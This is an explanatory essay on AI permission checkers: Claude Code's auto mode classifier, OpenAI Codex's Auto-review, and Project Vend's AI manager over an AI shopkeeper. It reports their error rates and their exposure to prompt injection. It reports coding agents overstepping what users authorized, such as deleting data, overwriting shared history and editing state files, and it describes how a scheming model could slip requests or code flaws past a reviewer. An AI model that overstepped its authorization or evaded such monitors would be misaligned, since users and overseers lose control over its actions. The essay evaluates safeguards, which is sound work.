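When the agent proposes an action, the harness first applies any fixed rules that the user or the organization has written. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule sends it to a person, and an allow rule normally lets it through. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, such as a rule permitting every Python command. Many users had written such rules to see fewer prompts, and leaving them on would have let the most dangerous commands skip the review.

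Next, the harness lets through read-only actions and edits to files inside the project folder. Anthropic reasons that programmers can inspect and undo these edits with version control. Edits to a few sensitive files, including Claude Code's own settings, are not exempt.

Everything else goes to the checker, which Anthropic calls a classifier, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. According to Anthropic's official documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, the checker is usually Claude Sonnet 5, whichever model the agent runs on. If the agent also runs on Sonnet 5, the agent and the checker are two copies of the same model with different instructions.

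The checker works in two stages. In the first, it is instructed to lean toward blocking and answers yes or no without reasoning. If it finds nothing wrong, the action runs. If it flags the action, it goes over the same material again in the second stage, this time reasoning before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so the second, which is slower and uses more compute, runs only occasionally. The second stage can correct false alarms, but it can't catch anything the first stage missed, and it can add misses by clearing an action that was rightly flagged.

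In both stages the checker compares the action with a list of block rules, then with a list of exceptions, and then determines whether the user authorized it. The March version had more than twenty block rules, including ones against destroying data, sending it outside the company, switching off logs and skipping a required review. As written, the standard for authorization is strict. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a whole batch of them. A clear request from the user can lift most blocks, but by August 2026 Anthropic had decided that the checker should block sending code or secrets to outsiders even when the user requests it. A user who still wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

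### What the checker reads

The checker receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's file of standing instructions. The harness removes all the agent's explanations and the results of its commands.

Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the checker into a bad decision. For example, an agent about to delete a branch might write that the user had implicitly approved this earlier, and a checker that read this might approve the deletion. Anthropic withholds the results because they include web pages and files written by strangers, the source of prompt injection. If a web page persuades the agent to send the user's passwords to an unknown address, the checker reads only the command and can reject it without having read the page.

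The company tried giving the checker the explanations and results too, but the checker got worse at catching overeager actions. When the company tried supplying only the commands, the checker missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things that the user had plainly asked for.

This choice leaves the checker without some facts it needs. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123. The agent may have found that number in a list of the user's jobs, or it may have guessed. The checker cannot determine which, because the list was a result and the checker does not see results. Anthropic has since supplied a few facts through the harness instead of the agent. For instance, before a command that would discard unsaved changes to the code, the harness checks whether there are any and passes the answer to the checker.

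A separate scanner reads incoming results before the agent does and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attack. An attacker therefore has to get past the scanner, redirect the agent, and make it produce a command that looks acceptable to a checker that never read the attacker's text. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, 72 attacks, each tried ten times, all failed against three Claude models in auto mode. However, with the checks switched off, attacks on the company's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average, so the test could show little about what auto mode adds.

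In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after Anthropic's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) is not yet convinced by auto mode. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a malicious command that fetches some model files before the tests. The command would look like an ordinary setup step to a checker, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could catch it.

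### Hand-offs and repeated denials

Claude Code can split its work among helper agents called subagents. The main agent's instructions to a subagent appear where the user's messages would normally be. A task that the user never asked for would therefore look authorized to anyone reviewing only the subagent.

To prevent this, the checker reviews the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with what the user said. It then reviews the subagent's actions under the same rules as the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the checker reviews the whole history in case planted text took control of the subagent partway through, but at that point it can only attach a warning to the results. These checks make it harder for agents to get around a limit by passing requests to each other, the danger Jing's source described.

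After a block, the harness instructs the agent to look for a safer way and not to work around the refusal. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one extra attempt instead of stopping the job. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the user starts getting prompts again. Users cannot change these limits.

Some sessions run unattended, so Claude Code has nobody to prompt. In March, it shut down such a session when the session reached either limit. According to Anthropic's later documentation, the blocked action still does not run, but the agent keeps working. This is more convenient for long jobs but a weaker safeguard, because an agent that keeps proposing dangerous actions gives the checker more chances to miss one.

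### The March 2026 results

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it published results for both stages on three sets of actions: 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in ordinary work | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
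| Misses among artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95 percent of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tried to overwrite the shared history of the code. The checker treated the request as permission to do so, although the user had not mentioned the history. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions, but every fix it found caused too many other errors.

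The 17 percent figure is based on 52 actions, nine of which the checker missed, so the 95 percent confidence interval is about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a checker to catch.

A worked example shows what the rates mean in practice. Suppose an organization's agents take 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. (The 20 is an assumption, because nobody knows the real number.)

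| | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 19 | 1 | 848 |
| Both stages | 17 | 3 | 40 |

With both stages, the checker stops 17 dangerous actions, misses three, and makes 40 unnecessary blocks. The first stage alone would stop two more dangerous actions but make about 800 more unnecessary blocks, and the organization's programmers would probably switch the checker off. Given the confidence interval, the three misses could as easily be two or six.

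Whether three misses are acceptable depends on what would have happened otherwise. With no checks, all 20 dangerous actions would have gone through. But Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reads every prompt carefully. The case for making it the default therefore depends on how many people do so.

### How closely people read the prompts

By August 2026 the share of prompts that users approved had reached 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. For comparison, Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. This shows that users are willing to say no, but they may reject a plan because they want a different design, and a single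 command gives them less to disagree with.

Users' settings are better evidence. In June, a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks off. About half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Many users had, in effect, already stopped reviewing.

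Independent surveys support this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Some of this may be sensible, since the action could be as harmless as reading a file. But a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code, so careful code review does not make up for careless approval. Another study of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver.

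Even attentive users may miss a harmful command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzed reports of agents damaging or leaking files, concluded that neither users nor agents can reliably recognize a command's effects on files. A prompt normally shows only the command, so the user has to work out its effects.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

To compare people with auto mode directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers did coding work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

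The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent). The testers stopped about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change. The testers' decline is what one would expect from approval fatigue, but each tester saw just one planted command, so it compares different people at different points in a session and does not track individuals over time.

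Anthropic also found that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode let through. It follows that both blocked 137 and both missed 110. Adding one of these testers as a second reviewer would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Testers blocked 5 percent of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15 percent of the rest. Their errors were correlated with auto mode's, probably because some commands looked less alarming to both.

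The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the design favored auto mode in at least two ways. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they presumably looked less carefully than a programmer whose company's database is at stake. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode's known weakness is deciding whether a user has authorized something. In addition, Anthropic ran the comparison and sells the product that did better. Willison accepts that constant prompts do not produce safe behavior, but he points out that auto mode still let through 11 percent of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation.

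People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people with no software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions in areas such as email and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action themselves, some had an AI reviewer, and some wrote standing rules in advance. The people who approved each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the overreach than the group that wrote rules, and the AI reviewer blocked 14.5 points more than that group. The 5.6-point difference between human approval and AI review is too small to show that either was better.

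Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, after practicing on examples of each kind of consequence, so they were alert and knew what to look for. Anthropic's testers were busy with something else. People can probably do this job reasonably well for a short time if it is their main task, but programmers don't normally encounter permission prompts that way.

### Harm in real sessions

In May and June 2026, Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use by examining sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from customers who had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

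These were real projects with real consequences, unlike those in the experiment with paid testers. But the users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If a blocked attempt is enough to get a session flagged, the auto mode group would include many sessions in which nothing harmful happened, and that alone would make its percentage look low. The result fits the claim that auto mode prevents harm but would not establish it without the experiment.

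Anthropic also strengthened the checker against attacks written by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and the checker then missed 7 percent of Apollo's attacks, down from 12 percent.

### Tasks with unstated limits

Auto mode's worst results come from tasks in which the user's request does not make clear what the agent may act on. In April, shortly after the launch, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) published the first independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as canceling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The goal was always clear, but the request did not specify exactly which targets the user meant, how many, or how risky the change was. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something. Of those that went beyond what the user had authorized, auto mode let 81.0 percent through (95 percent confidence interval,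 73.8 to 87.4 percent).

Part of the reason is that the checker never reviewed 93 of the 253 actions, because they were edits to files inside the project folder. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, gives the overall counts. Together with the rates that Ji and colleagues report for the actions the checker did review, they make it possible to separate the two sources of error:

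| | Unauthorized, let through | Unauthorized, blocked | Authorized, let through | Authorized, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed (160) | 64 | 27 | 47 | 22 |
| Never reviewed (93) | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| Total (253) | 115 | 27 | 89 | 22 |

The unreviewed edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. Many came from tasks in which the agent could not find the usual command for deleting old files and instead edited the files that recorded their state. Anthropic exempted such edits because a programmer can undo them, but that reasoning fits source code better than it fits a file that controls something already running.

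Reviewing every edit would not have solved most of the problem. The checker missed 64 of the 91 unauthorized actions it reviewed, or 70.3 percent. If it had also reviewed the other 51 and missed the same share, about 100 of the 142 unauthorized actions would still have gone through. It also blocked 31.9 percent of the authorized actions it reviewed, so leniency alone does not explain its errors.

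Ji and colleagues note that the 70.3 percent does not contradict Anthropic's 17 percent. In Anthropic's 52 cases, somebody had noticed that the agent overstepped. Ji and colleagues wrote their requests to be ambiguous, and more than half of the resulting actions were unauthorized, which is surely far more than in ordinary work. Neither figure is the miss rate for everyday use, but they show that the rate depends heavily on how clearly the user has said what is allowed.

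Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested that explanation in November (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). They ran the same 128 requests on a newer version of Claude Code, whose checker let through 13 of 24 unauthorized actions (54 percent) and blocked 37 percent of the authorized ones. The AI reviewer in OpenAI's Codex let through 93 percent of its own agent's unauthorized actions. Twenty-four actions are too few to show that Claude Code's checker had improved since April. The checker was also inconsistent. When the researchers resubmitted the 24 actions with the same requests, it let through 10 one time and 16 another.

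They then looked at what information was available to the checkers. Across the three products they tested, the answer key classed 143 actions as unauthorized, but 132 of those broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files belonging to a range of work tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership.

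The researchers added one sentence to each request saying what the agent was allowed to change. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 67 to 8 percent and its false alarms from 42 to 2 percent. Moving a threshold could not have reduced both. The extra sentence helped the agent at least as much as the checker. When Claude Code restarted the tasks with it, the agent proposed no unauthorized actions, and the share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25 to 94 percent.

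It is debatable whether a checker should be faulted for not enforcing a rule it was never given. A human reviewer with only the same request might well have approved the deletion. But Anthropic set the standard that whatever the agent chooses for itself is unauthorized. Its list of actions that auto mode should block includes an agent that was asked to "cancel my job" and picked the job with the closest name. By that standard, the checker should have blocked many of these actions because the request was unclear, even without knowing the rule.

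A better model may not be enough. When Yang and colleagues replaced the checker with the more capable Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell to one in 24, but only because the new model refused to perform the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of tasks in which every action was legitimate, false alarms rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

The experiment also measured the effect of withholding earlier results from the checker, using a standard checking procedure with ten model settings. Even when the request stated the limits, checkers missed 60 percent of unauthorized job cancellations, because the command contained only a job number. When they could also read the earlier results, which showed whose job it was, they missed 4 percent. However, an attacker would plant text in those same results, and the study did not test planted text in what the checker reads. Having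 the harness look up the owner and pass on only that fact, much as Claude Code already does with unsaved changes, might provide most of the benefit with less of the risk.

In the study, the extra sentence came from the answer key, so it was always complete and correct. In practice, users would have to write it themselves. A busy programmer would leave things out, and nobody has measured how much of the improvement would remain.

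### The default, and where a person should still decide

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. According to its current documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode for everyone who uses them interactively in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code, while older versions do so only on some plans. Users can switch back to manual approval at any time, and a company's administrators can turn auto mode off for everybody.

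Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This is sensible, since a 17 percent miss rate is hard to accept when one miss could delete a customer database. But the reviewer needs to be more careful than the average tester in the company's study. Someone who reviews a few production changes a week is more likely to be that careful than someone who has just clicked through 50 prompts.

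A user can also tell the agent in conversation not to do something, such as publishing code before a review. The checker treats this as a reason to block the action, even if its ordinary rules would allow it. But the checker finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, and Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space, so the instruction can disappear. Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule, which the harness enforces in every mode without consulting a model. Willison would keep agents away from any data or tools that could do harm, so that less depends on the checker's judgment.

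## OpenAI Codex: an AI reviewer at the edge of a sandbox

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works inside a sandbox and has to ask permission before acting outside it. It asked the user until late April 2026, when OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends these requests to a second AI agent instead. Codex also has a full access mode, which removes both the sandbox and the requests.

OpenAI built Auto-review for much the same reason that Anthropic built auto mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes users who switched to full access out of frustration and others who approved commands without understanding them. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had a rule that let any command starting with "python" run outside the sandbox. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with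 no sandbox or approvals.

### What the agent may do alone

By default, Codex can read files, edit those in the project folder and run commands there, but it cannot use the network. The computer's operating system enforces these limits. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, they also apply to any program Codex starts, so if the agent runs a test script that tries to upload a file, the upload fails. Even inside the project folder, Codex cannot change its own settings or git's record of earlier versions. It could therefore ruin changes not yet committed to git, but not the versions already stored there.

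With these defaults, the PocketOS deletion would have needed approval, because the agent had to use the network to send Railway the command. The agent probably could have found the token without approval, since Codex may read files without asking. Users can prevent this by making particular files unreadable. The cloud version of Codex removes stored secrets before the agent starts work.

### From request to decision

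Suppose the agent needs to download a software package. The sandbox blocks the network, so the agent asks to run the download outside it. Codex holds the command and passes the request to the reviewer, along with a shortened transcript of the session. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the transcript typically contains the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant commands and their results. It leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer rarely looks up missing facts, though it can do so as long as it changes nothing.

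The reviewer considers how risky the action is and how clearly the user authorized it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need enough authorization from the user, and the reviewer is supposed to always deny critical-risk actions. The policy focuses mainly on data leaks, searches for passwords or tokens, lasting damage to security settings, and irreversible destruction. If the review crashes or takes too long, the action does not run.

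Unlike auto mode's checker, this reviewer sees the results of earlier commands and the agent's visible updates. This lets it find out, for example, whose job the agent is about to cancel, but also exposes it to planted text and the agent's own arguments.

A command runs outside the sandbox once the reviewer approves it. This makes some requests much harder to judge than others. A command to download one named file does roughly what it appears to do, but a command to run a Python script could do anything the script contains, and the reviewer may not have read the script.

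When the reviewer denies a request, it sends the agent its reason. Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result through a workaround, but to find a substantially safer method or stop and ask the user. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can still deny it. After three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex ends the agent's current turn. At the normal denial rate of about 1 percent, an agent would hardly ever reach either limit unless it kept making similar requests.

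### Why the agent does not review itself

Trębacz and colleagues argue against letting the working agent decide for itself which actions are safe, because OpenAI optimizes that agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as another obstacle. The separate reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run, and OpenAI can test and improve it without changing the agent that writes the code.

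This is a weaker separation of duties than the version with two clerks. At launch the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, set to reason only briefly. Two models from the same company might well overlook the same danger, even if neither has any reason to help the other. OpenAI found that more capable models were better at both spotting risk and working out what the user wanted, so the reviewer's quality also depends on how much the company spends on each review.

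OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Turning it on does not enlarge the sandbox, but it lets an AI system, instead of a person, approve actions outside the sandbox. Under Bucci and Lu's distinction between advising and executing, the reviewer is executing.

### 720 requests in 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how this works with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

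| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Codex interrupted its users three times with Auto-review, compared with the 720 times it would have with manual approval. This fits OpenAI's broader estimate that sessions stop to ask a person roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review. The proportions depend on the work and the user's sandbox settings.

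Most of the reduction in reviews comes from the sandbox, which handles 93 percent of the actions without a model having to judge them. OpenAI therefore advises customers who get too many requests to adjust the sandbox first, such as by adding a second folder that the agent regularly needs. It also suggests allowing narrow commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, instead of everything that starts with "python". These changes are better than making the reviewer approve more requests.

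The reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99 percent. That could be the record of an excellent reviewer or a useless one, depending on how many of the requests were dangerous. Here are three invented cases in which the reviewer denies exactly seven requests:

| Dangerous requests (of 720) | Dangerous ones denied | Miss rate | Harmless ones denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 0% | 0 |
| 70 | 7 | 90% | 0 |
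| 7 | 0 | 100% | 7 |

OpenAI checked the reviewer against requests that users had approved in March 2026, and the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of them. OpenAI sensibly presents this rate as a measure of convenience. If those users were always right, the false-alarm rate was 0.9 percent. But OpenAI built Auto-review partly because users approve things they shouldn't, so some of the reviewer's denials may have been correct, and some of its approvals may have repeated a user's mistake.

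OpenAI also gives an "effective approval rate" of 99.93 percent for all actions, which matches the 9,993 actions that went ahead in the snapshot. This rate is even less informative about safety, because it counts all actions inside the sandbox as approved even though they were not reviewed.

### The April 2026 safety tests

OpenAI's internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions to measure how often the reviewer missed them, so OpenAI used partly synthetic test sets. In one set, the agent overreached with no attacker involved, by sending data somewhere the user had not intended, weakening security or doing something irreversible. The reviewer missed 9.7 percent of these cases and denied the rest.

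In the prompt injection test, the reviewer denied 99.3 percent of malicious attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload files to an outside address. Across all categories, which also include destructive deletions and tampering with data, the rate was 90.2 percent, according to a footnote. That puts the overall miss rate at 9.8 percent, 14 times the 0.7 percent for the first three categories.

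Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. This may be right, since an attack that uses a web page to get a temporary file deleted does little harm. But the researchers presumably disagreed in some cases, and the post doesn't give the number. For an organization worried about losing a database, 90.2 percent is the more relevant figure, because the 99.3 percent figure excludes deletions.

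The reviewer did better on the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench, where it scored 96.1 percent. A sequence of actions counts as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any one of them. A six-step attack therefore gives the reviewer several chances to catch it, though a rejection at the last step may come too late to prevent all the harm.

If the 90.3 percent rate held in ordinary work and all seven denials in the snapshot were justified, there would have been about eight dangerous requests, and the reviewer would have missed one. This is only a rough estimate, since invented cases may be easier or harder to recognize than real ones. OpenAI's post also doesn't give the number of cases in each test, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error. OpenAI's miss rate of 9.7 percent, compared with Anthropic's 17 percent, doesn't show that Codex has the better reviewer, because Anthropic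 tested real overreach and OpenAI used invented cases.

OpenAI has released new versions of Codex and its models since April, and outsiders have tested some of them. The reviewer did far worse in the November test by Yang and colleagues than in OpenAI's April tests, but the November test depended mostly on unstated rules, while OpenAI's used actions with a recognizable danger, such as leaking secrets.

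### The Trajectory Labs comparison

The test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026 also covered Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers counted a prompt injection as successful if it led to an action that could do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or committing financial fraud. They ran each setup through 72 scenarios ten times, for 720 attempts. The Codex counts below are calculated from the percentages Anthropic published.

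| Setup | Successful attacks (of 720) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with full access | 137 | 19.03% |
| Codex with Auto-review | 42 | 5.83% |
| Claude Code with checks off (average across models) | Fewer than 1 | 0.09% |
| Claude Code in auto mode (each of three models) | 0 | 0% |

Codex in Auto-review mode suffered about 70 percent fewer successful attacks than Codex with full access. The sandbox accounts for part of this reduction, because full access removes both the sandbox and the reviewer, and the test does not separate their effects. The reviewer did not necessarily make a bad decision in each of the 42 attacks that still succeeded. It sees only actions that require approval, and an attack might have worked through actions that did not.

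Claude Code did better than Codex as a complete product, but the test can't show which company has the better checker, because the Claude models hardly needed auto mode's help. Comparing the checkers would require giving both the same malicious actions to judge.

Anthropic paid for the test and sells one of the products, but the design did not obviously favor Claude in every respect. Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios from Anthropic and had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, so if anything, one might expect them to work better on other Claude models than on OpenAI's. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran at its maximum reasoning setting, while the Claude models ran at a high setting.

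The choice of browser tool is a bigger problem. Both products used Trajectory Labs' tool, which lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own browser extensions. This kept the conditions equal, but OpenAI's models were more vulnerable in browser tasks, so the missing safeguards could have made more difference to Codex. Ten attempts at one scenario also provide less evidence than ten separate scenarios. The 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios, and one improvement to Auto-review might have prevented many of them. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review the week before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the update could change the results.

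### What the reviewer never sees

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". When OpenAI tested the system by attacking it, people and AI models found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands the user had not authorized. OpenAI was working on fixes but did not expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees.

They also say that Auto-review is not a defense against scheming, in which a model strategically hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless. The sandbox also lets it edit the project's code without going through the reviewer, so it could add a flaw that does damage after a programmer installs the program elsewhere.

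For its own staff, OpenAI therefore adds controls that don't depend on Auto-review's judgment. According to OpenAI's (2026) account of its internal use of Codex, administrators require the agent to work in a sandbox, and employees cannot override this to get full access. Codex may connect to approved internet addresses, can never connect to certain others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. The company also logs users' requests, the agent's actions and the approval decisions. When security software raises an alarm about Codex, another AI agent reads these logs and passes its analysis to the security team.

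OpenAI separately monitors its internal agents for signs that they are acting against a user's intentions. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the system OpenAI described in March 2026 used an AI model to read each session after it ended, including the agent's hidden reasoning, and send suspicious cases to people. This monitor could notice patterns that Auto-review might miss, spread across many actions that each looked harmless, but only after the session had ended. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a later version with several layers of automated checks and investigation, intended to let people step in before an incident gets worse.

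Rein and Kaufman (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026) found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on July 21, during a three-week exercise with deep access to the company's systems. OpenAI has since said that it patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. METR, the AI safety group that published the findings, had not evaluated this claim when Claims Journal reported it (*AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026).

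## Anthropic's office shop: an AI manager over an AI shopkeeper

While the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex judge computer commands, Project Vend applied AI review to business decisions, with one AI agent needing another's approval. The experiment, by Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs, began with a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom, run as a business by a version of Claude named Claudius. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius got an AI manager called Seymour Cash.

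In the first phase Claudius worked alone and lost money. Anthropic reported that customers talked it into handing out discount codes and that it gave away items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25 percent staff discount when 99 percent of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to say yes.

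### Two limits on the shopkeeper

Cash set sales targets, and Claudius reported to it in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Anthropic hoped that a manager would put a stop to the indiscriminate discounts and giveaways. In one message to Claudius, Cash wrote, "All financial decisions require CEO approval," and ruled out any price with a profit margin below 50 percent. (The same message gave the gap between the shop's revenue and its target, and got the subtraction wrong by $63.55.)

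Anthropic also did not give Claudius access to a payment interface, so Claudius had to go through a person to buy anything.

A customer could not persuade Claudius to break the second limit, because Claudius had no means of paying a supplier. The first limit was a sentence in a message, and Anthropic does not mention any software that would have rejected a discount Cash had not approved. The shop may not always have followed the margin rule either. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, which describes Anthropic's sales charts, reports that the shop sold its own branded hats at a 50 percent loss. Anthropic is not sure why they were so cheap.

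Still, the main problem seems to have been what the manager approved, rather than disobedience by the agents under it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a deployment, very likely this one, in which an AI chief executive had supervised two other agents for months. Andon Labs had not seen either agent try to overrule or sidestep the chief executive's decisions.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

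After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of items given away halved. Cash denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

As with Codex's reviewer, a high approval rate does not by itself prove bad judgment, since some leniency is fair, such as a refund for an item that never arrived. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A refund gives up the whole price rather than part of it, as a discount does, and a store credit lets the customer take something else later without paying.

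In the made-up example below, every item in the shop sells for $15, a discount takes $3 off, and the numbers change by the proportions Anthropic reported.

| Concession | Number before | Number after | Revenue given up before | Revenue given up after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | 100 | 20 | $300 | $60 |
| Free items | 10 | 5 | $150 | $75 |
| Refunds | 10 | 30 | $150 | $450 |
| Store credits | 10 | 20 | $150 | $300 |
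| Total | 130 | 75 | $750 | $885 |

The shop makes far fewer concessions but gives up more money. This result depends on the starting numbers, which Anthropic did not publish. With 300 discounts at the start instead of 100, the total would have fallen from $1,350 to $1,005. It is unclear whether Cash reduced the shop's losses overall, but the 80 percent drop in discounts overstates the improvement.

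Losses could shift from discounts to refunds because a limit on discounts doesn't change the customer's wish for a better deal or Claudius's tendency to please the customer. Cash's margin rule applied to the price at the time of sale, so it didn't cover later refunds. To avoid this, an organization should limit the total value an agent can give away in a week, in any form, and have the payment system track that total.

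Discounting store credit can be especially expensive. In another of Andon Labs' shops, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" at which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. One customer persuaded it to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and then to let the customer pay the $1,000 out of that credit. The agent eventually asked Andon Labs for guidance and canceled the happy hour orders.

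### What else changed

The figures compare the shop before and after Cash arrived, but Anthropic changed many other things during the experiment. It replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and it rewrote Claudius's instructions. It also gave Claudius software for tracking customers, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, which might have reduced sales at a loss even without a manager.

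Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would reduce discounts no matter who approved them. Meanwhile, the business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to New York and London. More sales normally bring more refunds, so Cash's leniency may not explain the whole increase. Anthropic notes that the two phases were not clearly separated.

The timing suggests that Cash, the AI chief executive, deserves little credit for the eventual profits. In late August 2025, Andon Labs wrote that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, though Cash had already been working for months. Anthropic's chart, as The Decoder describes it, shows steady weekly profits only from October. A fair test would have compared similar shops running at the same time with the same model and tools, some with a manager and some without. Anthropic had enough machines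 to try a rough version of this test but did not report doing so.

### Checklists and separate jobs

Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money in spite of Cash, the AI manager, and that its pressure on Claudius, the shopkeeper, "might even have been a hindrance". Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. They also distracted each other. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs has seen this kind of escalation in many models, and reports that in extreme cases the agents stop using their tools efficiently. Stronger instructions eventually curbed it in Cash.

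Anthropic gives more credit to procedures. Claudius used to promise a low price and quick delivery when a customer requested a new product. Now it had to research both before answering. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the promises became more realistic.

These procedures were also only instructions, so instructions can clearly improve an agent's work, in this case by correcting a careless habit. Resisting a customer who is trying to deceive the agent is harder, and Anthropic found that Claudius improved much more in good-faith dealings than in adversarial ones.

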